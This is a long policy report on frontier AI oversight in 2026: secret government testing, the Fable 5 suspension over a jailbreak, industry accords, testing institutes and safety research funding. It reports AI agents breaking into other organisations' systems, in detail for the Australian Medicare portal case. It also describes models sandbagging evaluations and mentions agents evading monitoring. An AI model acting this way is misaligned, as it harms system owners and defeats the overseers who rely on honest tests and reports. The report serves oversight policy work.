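5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of power grids or banks, for example, can fix their systems early.

The 30-day period in step 4 ends when the first outside partner gets the model, not at public release, as news reports often said. If a company shows a model to partners weeks before the public, the government gets access even earlier. The benchmarks cover only hacking, so the framework would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone design a pathogen. Sacks said that the framework was for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not for small updates. The order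 doesn't include that limit, so whether small updates are covered depends on where the NSA's director sets the threshold.

Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This reassured companies, but the clause applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those laws to halt access to two models.

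The order's firmest provisions are addressed to agencies. Officials had 30 days to issue binding instructions on defending civilian government systems and to set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The Attorney General is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures don't depend on a developer's consent and would help even if a dangerous model came from abroad.

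### The secret framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed the industry a few days later. The White House then declined to publish the framework.

Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from leaks. People familiar with the plans expected it to mirror the tests the government was already running. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico story reporting that the reviews would cover only the most capable American models and exempt cheaper ones. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results or even that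 a review took place, so outsiders can't be certain who has used the framework. The clearest case is OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and had found the process "productive".

Semafor's columnist defended the secrecy, arguing that there is little to hide. Nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the framework's real use is to help the government find out early what new models can do. Some of that knowledge would help American hackers as well as American defenders, and any government would want to keep it private.

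Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* took the opposite view, arguing that a secret evaluation can't give the public a second opinion on a laboratory's claims, which is the point of an outside evaluation. People may suspect that a model passed or failed because its developer has friends or enemies in the White House. Officials could classify the details that would help an attacker and still publish the definition of a covered model and the criteria for evaluating one.

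This second argument is stronger, even for someone who accepts the first. An exam board can publish a syllabus without publishing the questions. Secrecy also hurts smaller developers, who have to decide whether to volunteer for a process they can't read about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview given to big companies, and groups from both left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. By then, federal agencies had also been sued over the secrecy, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

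"Voluntary" may overstate how free companies are. The legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026) suggests that participation could become close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 lends some support to this concern.

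### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company therefore had to disable both models for every customer. It did not explain why a restriction on foreign nationals required this, but a company that sells over the internet has no quick way to check each user's citizenship. Anthropic's other models remained available.

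The directive could apply to foreigners in California because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. Companies call this a "deemed export". The rule normally affects a few engineers in a laboratory, but in this case it affected anyone with an account.

The government did not publish the directive or its reasons. An American official confirmed that Commerce had issued it, but the explanation comes mostly from Anthropic. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of Anthropic's account, these safeguards limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. Anthropic said that the problem was narrow and common to other models, and that it had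 received no detailed written evidence. The jailbreak is therefore the most likely reason for the suspension, but outsiders have not been able to judge how serious it was.

According to Just Security, the legal basis was most likely an "is informed" letter of the kind that chip companies receive. If so, Commerce used it in a new way, because such letters usually stop sales to particular buyers and this one covered all foreigners.

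Export law was also a poor fit for the problem, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and the law gives Commerce no say over ordinary sales to Americans. If the danger was grave enough to justify the order, the order should have covered everyone. Commerce probably had no power to require that, and the order affected everyone only because Anthropic couldn't separate its American customers from its foreign ones.

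It is also unclear why only Anthropic received a directive. If other models had the same weakness, as the company claimed, the choice looks arbitrary, and the earlier fight with the Department of War led some people to suspect a grudge. But Anthropic had an interest in saying that its rivals were no safer, and the government may have had classified test results showing otherwise. Just Security suggested that Commerce could settle the question by publishing guidance on the nature of the threat, what a developer must do to remove it, and whether other models were likely to face similar restrictions.

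According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. The episode supports both sides of the argument about interim powers. It shows that the American government can get a model withdrawn within hours, which Britain, despite having testers, can't do to an American company. It also shows that a company can do little in response when it doesn't know what the complaint is.

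### Does the administration regularly block releases?

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants a federal AI law, made the much broader claim that the administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The sentence, from the executive summary of ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, doesn't name any models.

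The part about unspecified criteria is well supported. The NSA's benchmarks are classified, the framework is secret and the Fable 5 directive was private, so even a company that wanted to comply in advance would have had trouble finding out what the government's standards were.

The evidence does not show that the government regularly blocks releases. In the one well-documented case, that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government suspended models that customers were already using. Trump's request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from British testers delayed foreign testing rather than a release. The only confirmed review under the framework, that of Astra, did not end in a block, and OpenAI began releasing the model in early September.

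ARI might still be right, because a company that privately agreed to hold a model back for a few weeks would have little reason to announce it, and the government has no duty to. But the available evidence shows only that the administration has halted access to models once, for reasons it did not publish, and supporting the stronger claim would require a list of cases.

ARI's proposal shows how a statute could allow the same intervention with more protection for the company. Senior officials could order a developer to halt a dangerous activity or withdraw a model immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. If that law had been in force in June, Commerce would have had to take its evidence to court by Monday evening to extend its intervention.

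### The White House accord

By September the administration had a new reason to act, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the public was increasingly worried. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the main AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, which Trump described as "morally binding". The accord is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

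According to iDNES.cz (2026), the companies made four commitments. They will adopt robust internal controls to monitor what their models can do, form internal teams for that work, cooperate with independent outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) adds that the auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended, and that the companies will try to ensure their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

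That last promise matters because it concerns loss of control, which America's AI Action Plan had not assigned to anyone and the June order barely addresses. The accord covers what a model might do without being asked, as well as the human misuse that the order focuses on.

On 3 December officials met the companies again and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) carried the White House's statement:

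- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls.
- By the same day, each "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether the company has complied.

The companies committed to the standards and the auditors, but they will only aim to hold the meeting at which someone asks whether the company has kept its word, which is where a firm promise would be most useful. The agreed milestones also do not require an auditor to publish anything. A company could meet every date with an auditor who saw very little and a committee that met once. Even so, the dates improve on the promises companies made to Biden in 2023, because by February anyone can ask each company for the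 name of its auditor and the date of the meeting.

The administration defends this approach partly because it trusts the companies. AP's *AI companies will ‘self-police,’ Trump says* (2026) reports that Trump said at the signing, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing." The administration also cites the race with China, its main reason for having no frontier law. There is a practical argument too, since the companies understand their systems better than any agency does and can change an internal control in a week. The accord came out of a single meeting, while Congress has spent years failing to agree on a bill.

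The agents' break-ins are mixed evidence for this case. The companies disclosed them, as self-policing requires, but both companies' existing internal safety rules had not stopped the agents. ARI's main objection is that self-regulation is unstable because developers can rewrite their commitments whenever they like. The accord does little about that, since each company still sets its own minimum standards. It would be much stronger if all six had to meet the same standards.

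A self-regulatory organisation could write common standards for AI companies. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a plan under which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, could permit industry leaders to set up such a body for safety and security. Clayton is familiar with this approach because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. That body can fine brokers and expel them from the business because federal law requires most of them to belong to it. Without a similar law, an AI organisation could expel a company from its membership but could not stop it from releasing models.

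The White House has also considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. To do so, the White House would need a statute that allows it. The June order can't supply the authority, the Defense Production Act would support a duty to report but not a duty to hire auditors, and export law applies only when something goes to a foreigner. Procurement is probably the best route, because the government could require an audit from any developer that wants to sell to it. Developers that don't need the government's business could still refuse.

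## Building the capacity to watch, test and respond

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department got two models withdrawn within hours. Officials can use that power well only if they know what the models can do, notice when something has gone wrong and have people ready to deal with it. This state capacity has four functions: monitoring the field, testing models, warning decision-makers and responding to incidents.

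### What each function needs

Monitoring means following what developers build, how fast others catch up and what goes wrong. It takes analysts who can read technical papers, and some who can handle classified intelligence. Much of the material is public, so a team of twenty might cost $5 million a year, assuming $250,000 per person with overheads. Unreleased models are harder to monitor, because developers often use their most capable models internally well before release, and officials learn about them only from the developer or its employees. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025), a plan from a Washington think tank, therefore asks Congress to give AI whistleblowers more protection.

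Testing needs engineers who can draw out a model's full abilities, since an unskilled tester will underrate them. These engineers need access to the model before release, for weeks rather than days, and preferably without the filters that block dangerous requests. Tests of hacking ability also require simulated networks to attack, and tests of biology require specialists with security clearance. This is expensive, largely because the engineers and specialists could earn far more at the companies whose models they test.

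Warning means getting a finding to someone who can act on it while there is still time. It costs little because it requires only a few staff with security clearances, a list of whom to call, and an agreement on what is serious enough to justify a call, but governments tend to neglect it. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that researchers have built many tools for discovering dangerous capabilities but far fewer for ensuring that a discovery leads to action.

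To respond to AI incidents, governments need people on duty day and night, a contact at each developer who will answer their calls, and logs of what the model did. Cyber agencies already have most of this for ordinary hacking. For AI they also need someone who can tell whether an agent was following a criminal's instructions or acting on its own, so they know whether to look for a criminal or call the developer.

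### The second line of the Gladstone plan

Harris and colleagues put monitoring in their first line of effort, with the observatory, and use the second mainly to prepare for warning and response. It has four actions:

- set up working groups across agencies for each of the plan's lines of effort
- educate and train officials, whose understanding of advanced AI is uneven
- develop a framework of indications and warnings
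- write contingency plans for particular scenarios

"Indications and warnings" is a term from military intelligence. During the Cold War, Western analysts kept lists of things the Soviet bloc would probably have to do before it attacked, such as recalling reservists or moving fuel forward. No single item proved that an attack was coming, but several together justified alerting senior commanders. For AI, the list might include a sudden improvement at hacking, an unexplained purchase of chips, or agents that try to evade monitoring.

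Contingency planners choose a scenario, such as a foreign state stealing a model's weights, and work out who would do what in the first hour, day and week, and under which legal power. Much of the value comes from finding gaps. For instance, they might discover that no agency can order a cloud company to shut down a stolen copy.

A warning is useful only if it sets off a response that officials have already prepared. The table shows an example indicator with its trigger and response. All numbers are illustrative.

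| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Criminals use a freely downloadable model to attack hospitals and utilities |
| Indicator | How often a new frontier model, with its filters off, takes over a simulated company network without human help |
| Measurement | The national institute runs 50 attempts on each major model before release |
| Trigger | Five successes |
| Warning | The cyber agency's duty officer hears the same day, and the minister within 24 hours |
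| Prepared response | A three-month programme to fix the flaws the model used, starting with essential services |
| Legal power | Existing powers over operators of essential services |
| End | A review after 90 days lifts or renews the alert |

The indicator tracks the best closed models because downloadable ones usually follow some months behind. If that lag is L, the institute takes D to detect the capability and the repairs take R, then the time to spare is

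S = L − D − R

If the lag is six months, detection takes one month and repairs take three, the government has two months to spare. If the lag shrinks to four months, it has no time to spare, and planners would need a lower trigger or faster repairs.

The number of attempts also affects how reliable a test is. Suppose a model that succeeds 4% of the time is tolerable and one that succeeds 20% of the time is an emergency. If the institute runs 50 attempts and raises an alert at five or more successes, it will flag the tolerable model about 5% of the time and miss the dangerous one about 2% of the time. If it runs only ten attempts and raises an alert at one or more successes, the threshold is still 10%, but false alarms rise to 34% and misses to 11%. If nine in ten new models are tolerable, about three-quarters of the alerts from the ten-attempt test will be false, and ministers will soon stop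 reading them.

Even a well-funded test can underestimate what a model can do, because some models deliberately perform worse when they recognise an evaluation. Mehta calls this "sandbagging" and cites experiments that found it in frontier models. A low score should therefore carry less weight than a high one as evidence of a model's abilities.

### The British, American and European bodies

Three public bodies do most of the government testing and supervision of Western frontier models.

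| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About £66 million a year (2025) | About $10 million a year | €46.5 million to start |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | Money for about 40 (estimate) | About 125 (2025), on all its tasks |
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | Part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, with no power to enforce | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act |
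| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement or by demand |
| If a company refuses | No penalty | No penalty | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The estimate of 40 American staff is the budget reported by the Associated Press divided by the same assumed cost per person as before. It assumes that none of the budget is spent on computing.

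AISI, the British institute, grew out of a 2023 government taskforce staffed partly by people from frontier laboratories. It has advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, which is very high for the civil service but modest for the industry. Developers give it access under agreements that are mostly unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how long testers have or who decides what they may publish.

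CAISI, the American centre, began as the AI Safety Institute under Biden. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and shifted its focus towards standards and innovation. According to Mehta, its evaluations now concentrate on demonstrable cyber, biological and chemical risks, which leaves loss of control mostly outside its work.

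The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process for testing frontier models but gave CAISI no part in it. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the centre had recently announced testing agreements with developers but was told to take the announcement down while the White House worked out the order. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer now at the security company HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask whether the centre's role was shrinking or changing. A White House spokesperson replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, and the Commerce Department declined to explain.

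The order's choice of the National Security Agency is defensible, because the agency knows more about hacking than a standards body does and can keep the benchmarks secret. But the order covers only hacking, so it gives nobody the job of testing for anything else. The administration has since renamed CAISI again instead of closing it, which suggests that the centre's role is changing rather than ending. Staffing may be a problem across the government. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that a "talent exodus" could open a gap between the administration's policy and what agencies can carry out.

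The EU AI Office has legal powers that both institutes lack. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists send the Office a formal alert about a model. The Office's enforcement powers began to apply only in August 2026, so it is too early to say how well it will use them. Its 125 staff also promote AI adoption and help companies comply with the law, so comparing its headcount with AISI's overstates how many people it has for testing.

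A government designing a new body would want testers like AISI's and legal powers like the AI Office's. If it can have only one at the start, it should probably choose the testers, because a good team takes years to build, while legal powers take effect on a set date. But it should ask for the powers at the same time.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. David Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

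Trump told the Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to the announcement quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. The White House has released little else, so the other details here come from press accounts of the Force's charter. The Force's subjects include biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force must report to Trump within 120 days on these risks, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the potential harm of too much regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement, but they may have begun later.

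The White House has not announced a budget for the Force or any power for it to give companies orders. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the charter calls for a better federal response under existing authorities, and that officials expect industry to lead in managing risk. The charter also reportedly raises the question of whether laboratories should be legally required to report breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Congress would probably have to pass a law to create a general duty of that kind.

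The Force may still be effective, because its members control agencies with budgets and legal powers. For example, it could quickly settle whether CAISI or the National Security Agency tests for biological risks. It is less suited to monitoring or response, which need full-time staff rather than Cabinet members. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force has no durable strategy backed by Congress, which fairly describes its legal position. The charter lets the White House extend the work past 120 days or transfer it to an agency. Transferring it to an agency with permanent staff would address part of her objection, although only Congress could make the arrangement last.

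### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research spending on medicines for skin conditions. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent found a way to run commands on the Medicare server, where it read internal files and wrote some of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

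The harm was therefore small, but the case is a good test of capacity because officials later released nearly 100 pages of correspondence about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from that correspondence. The dates below are Australian.

| Event | Date | Days since breach | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 | |
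| OpenAI has documented the incident | 12 August | 54 | 0 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September | 83 | 29 |
| Staff see the email | 11 September | 84 | 30 |
| The national cyber agency hears, and the portal goes offline | 15 September | 88 | 34 |
| The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear | 19 September | 92 | 38 |

The 84 days reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email.

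American state laws count reporting deadlines from discovery. OpenAI's email would have missed the general deadlines in both California and New York. California's fifteen days would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before the email, and New York's 72 hours on 15 August, though New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027. California also has a 24-hour limit, which applies only when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

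However, California's law would probably not have required a report, because it covers only "critical safety incidents", which mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's emergency office, and an Australian agency would have had to wait for that office to pass it on.

A shorter deadline would also not have reduced most of the delay. Of the 83 days before the email, 54 passed before OpenAI had documented the breach. It found the breach by reviewing billions of past runs after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI attributed the remaining weeks to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is reasonable, but a company can send a two-line warning first and the details later.

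The Australian government then took nine days to tell the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips that staff checked once a day, and a weekend followed. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September but rated the incident "low" in impact. The portal was offline within about half an hour of Services Australia telling the cyber agency. Australia had founded an AI Safety Institute earlier in the year, but nobody contacted it until day nine, when a minister's adviser pointed out that people would ask when the institute had heard.

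Officials also depended heavily on the company's account. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, and the briefing for the minister repeated this. But according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI's late-September statement lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The discrepancy shows why an agency should check a company's account against its own logs, as Services Australia was already doing.

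The government could have avoided most of its delay with two measures that would cost very little compared with a testing laboratory: a single national contact point with someone always on duty, and a rule that any report of an agent breaking into a public system goes to the cyber agency and the AI institute the same day. OpenAI has since apologised and, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*, promised a taskforce with independent Australian experts to work on notification. The government has set up its own taskforce, whose findings will inform AI legislation planned for 2027.

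### Proposals for early warning and emergencies

China has gone further than most countries in treating AI as a possible cause of national emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding afterwards. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in non-binding guidelines with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

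Zhang and colleagues argue that China has the regulatory framework but too few measures that would prevent a catastrophe, because its binding rules mostly concern content and ordinary security. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make each frontier developer maintain a frontier safety policy. In this policy, the developer states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what results would cross a threshold, and how it will respond. This covers the first two phases. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI already works this way, with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or release.

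The proposal has the advantage of building on a system Chinese officials already know. Its main weakness is that the developer would run the tests and write the thresholds, so the regulator would need testers able to check both. The proposal is also aimed at disasters that cause dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The Medicare breach would fall far below that level, but such small incidents are a government's best evidence of how a large one might begin. An emergency system should record them even if it does not respond to them.

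Mehta designed an early-warning system for the models that companies use internally, which is where the Medicare breach began. It borrows from banking regulation after the 2008 crisis, when supervisors began to watch for risks building up across the banking system as well as at individual banks. An equivalent risk in AI would be a jailbreak that works on several companies' agents because they are built alike.

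In the first layer, people at companies, institutes or universities who find a problem send a standard report to a government coordinator. The coordinator ranks it by severity, looks for similar reports from other laboratories and passes it to one of four working groups, which cover cyber, biology and chemistry, loss of control, and theft or sabotage of models. Each group has playbooks ready, for example to isolate a network or cut off access. Members from the laboratories step aside when their employer is involved.

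The second layer sets how much protection each model needs, using three measures. The first is Effective Compute-at-Risk, which estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the effective compute used in training, A is how autonomous the model is and R is how many users and systems it reaches. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model with C of 10^26 FLOP, A of 0.8 and R of 0.1 scores 8 × 10^24. If the company connects it to many more of its systems and R rises to 0.5, the score rises fivefold to 4 × 10^25 without any new training, and the model needs stricter controls.

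Cumulative Red-Team Hours count the time experts have spent attacking the model, weighted by how independent they are and how much access they had. The Alignment Robustness Score measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A company with a high ECAR or a low robustness score would face measures such as more audits, tighter limits on the model's tools and slower deployment. If a model crossed a danger threshold set in advance, the controls would tighten immediately.

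ECAR scores A and R relative to the industry's leaders, which looks wrong for this purpose. An unchanged model's score falls whenever a rival releases a more autonomous model, even though the unchanged one is as dangerous as before. Mehta regards this as an advantage because the scale keeps up with the industry, but a regulator would also want a fixed scale.

The system would start as a voluntary pilot. In the American version, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau would receive reports and CAISI would evaluate them, though Mehta acknowledges that neither has a mandate to demand reports or enforce anything. If the system had existed in August 2026, OpenAI's reviewers would have had an obvious place to send their finding. The news would then have reached Services Australia only if the American coordinator had an agreement to share reports with the Australian government. Mehta's plan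 for links between national coordinators is meant to provide such agreements.

### Can an institute that depends on companies be independent?

AISI and CAISI both test models that developers choose to hand over. Critics object that such an institute can't be independent, because a company that dislikes its findings can offer less access next time. The institute's staff know this, and may soften a report or avoid an awkward test without anyone asking them to. Egan and colleagues expect the problem to get worse, because companies will have more to lose from openness as their models become more capable.

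Defenders of these institutes can reply that taxpayers fund them and ministers answer for them, so companies have no direct control over their budgets or their staff's jobs. Companies also have reasons to cooperate, because they get free work from skilled testers, governments are large customers, and refusing would strengthen the case for a law.

Mehta's weights for red-team hours give a rough idea of how much access matters. He gives full access to a model's internals a weight of 1.0 and ordinary use from outside 0.2, though he stresses that these are placeholders. If an entirely independent institute tests from outside for 1,000 hours, that counts as 200 weighted hours. The same time counts as 300 for a company's own team, which has full access and an assumed independence weight of 0.3. An independent institute with only outside access can therefore learn less than the people it is meant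 to check.

The objection also applies more to good news than to bad. When an institute that needs a company's goodwill reports a serious flaw, people can believe it, because the institute had good reason to keep quiet. If it reports no flaw, the model may be safe, the testers may have seen too little, or they may have held back what they found. A minister can therefore use a voluntary institute to find problems but shouldn't use it to certify that a model is safe.

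Bank supervisors also depend on banks for information, but few people think this disqualifies them from supervising, because the law obliges banks to provide it. Governments could similarly legislate for a right to examine a model before release, for a fixed time and at a stated level of access, with freedom to publish the results. Egan and colleagues do not ask for this now, but they want the White House to have a plan for compulsory testing ready in case voluntary sharing fails. The restrictions on British testers in 2024 and 2026 give a British minister good grounds to think that voluntary sharing has already failed.

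## Funding safety research and turning it into standards

A legal right to examine models is only as useful as the tests officials can run, and nobody yet has a reliable test for some risks, above all loss of control. To help fill this gap, Harris and colleagues use the third line of the Gladstone plan to ask the US government to fund research on advanced AI safety and security directly, and to write safety and security standards, review them regularly and promote their use. The research would include alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. They want alignment methods that would still work on a system able to outperform humans in every economically important field, since methods that work on current models may fail on that one. They argue that investment in capabilities is outpacing safeguards, and that laboratories may be unable to handle their own systems.

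### Why governments pay for work that companies also do

Companies already do a lot of safety research, partly because customers want reliable products. But some results benefit the public a great deal and the company that funds them very little. For example, a method for detecting hidden aims in a model protects people most if every developer uses it, but a company that gives it to rivals earns nothing from them.

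The US government's main programme for such work is AI Forge, which grew out of America's AI Action Plan. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) runs it with the National Science Foundation and CAISI. It covers interpretability, control (keeping a system within its operators' intentions) and resistance to attack. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no immediate commercial payoff.

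Public money adds more to research on some problems than on others. One of the programme's challenges is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of actions, without access to the model's internals. Developers have less need for such a method because they can look inside their own models, but an agency would need one if an agent broke into its server. Another challenge is to build secure sandboxes, which keep an agent away from systems it shouldn't touch. After the break-ins of summer 2026, frontier companies have strong commercial reasons to build better sandboxes themselves, so public money probably adds less there.

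Outside researchers can also pursue ideas that would be bad for a company's business. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is using British public money to work on "Scientist AI", a design in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive anyone. A company that earns its revenue from agents is unlikely to assign its best researchers to such a project. OpenAI has made a similar case for outside research. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as saying that independent teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap".

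Regulators need tests that the developer didn't design. The US government's Action Plan assigns several related tasks, mostly to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. NIST is to publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and to support research on how to measure what AI systems do. CAISI is to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods. Other agencies are to fund places to try out AI in fields such as farming and health care.

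In the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, critics of the June 2026 executive order object that the same body sets the testing standard and decides which models it covers, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch the body's errors. They want federally funded research centres to assess the tests independently.

### Public money beside laboratory spending

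The sums are small. *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a Pentagon announcement from October 2026 reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, puts the cost of AI Forge at $40 million. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. The whole American programme therefore costs roughly what OpenAI spent in a day more than a year ago. Most of OpenAI's money went on making models more capable, and developers rarely publish their safety budgets, so government and company spending on safety can't be compared directly.

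The government spends far more on using AI than on making it safe. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*, by July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. That is 125 times the figure for AI Forge.

Public funding is also slow to produce results. The Action Plan called for the DARPA programme in July 2025. Officials and eight frontier companies met in January 2026 to agree on the research problems, and DARPA published the list in June. By late August, according to the programme's website, AI Forge had 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Each project is to last 12 months, so the first complete results can't arrive before late August 2027, more than two years after the plan. By then, frontier models will be several generations newer than those of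 July 2025.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), drawn up by scientists from many countries, states that current science doesn't fully cover the risks, so investment in research has to accelerate to keep pace with commercial growth in capabilities.

The complaint that the funding is too small is weaker than the complaint that it is too slow. A government only has to pay for the safety work that companies leave undone, not match their spending on capabilities, and much of that safety work needs salaries more than giant data centres. AI Forge's first round had a cap of $1.5 million per project. At that price, $40 million would pay for about 26 projects, which could make a real difference to a neglected problem. The delay is harder to excuse, and it especially harms research on specific models, because a finding about one model's weaknesses may be useless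 by the time a university publishes it. A better way of finding weaknesses will probably still be useful on the next model, so a slow funder should mostly pay for methods and tests.

### Choosing an instrument

Grants suit questions whose answers nobody can specify in advance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the largest recent example, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with more than £15 million from public, corporate and philanthropic partners. In February 2026 it named the first 60 projects and raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. More than 800 teams from 42 countries had applied, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, so about one in thirteen succeeded. One project, at Stanford, is testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. Its inventors designed it to follow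 a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. No product depends on this optimiser yet and it may not work on large models, so it is a good use of a grant.

The project also shows a weakness of grants, which is that they can depend on money from AI companies. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business are also partners. OpenAI says its gift doesn't affect which projects the institute picks. That is plausible for a single round, but a fund that hopes for another gift has a reason not to displease the donor, just as an institute that hopes for continued access to models has a reason not to displease the developer.

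The other weakness is a lack of continuity, without which a university can't keep a research team together. In February the institute promised to open applications for the next round in the summer. By mid-August it had closed applications and thought a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

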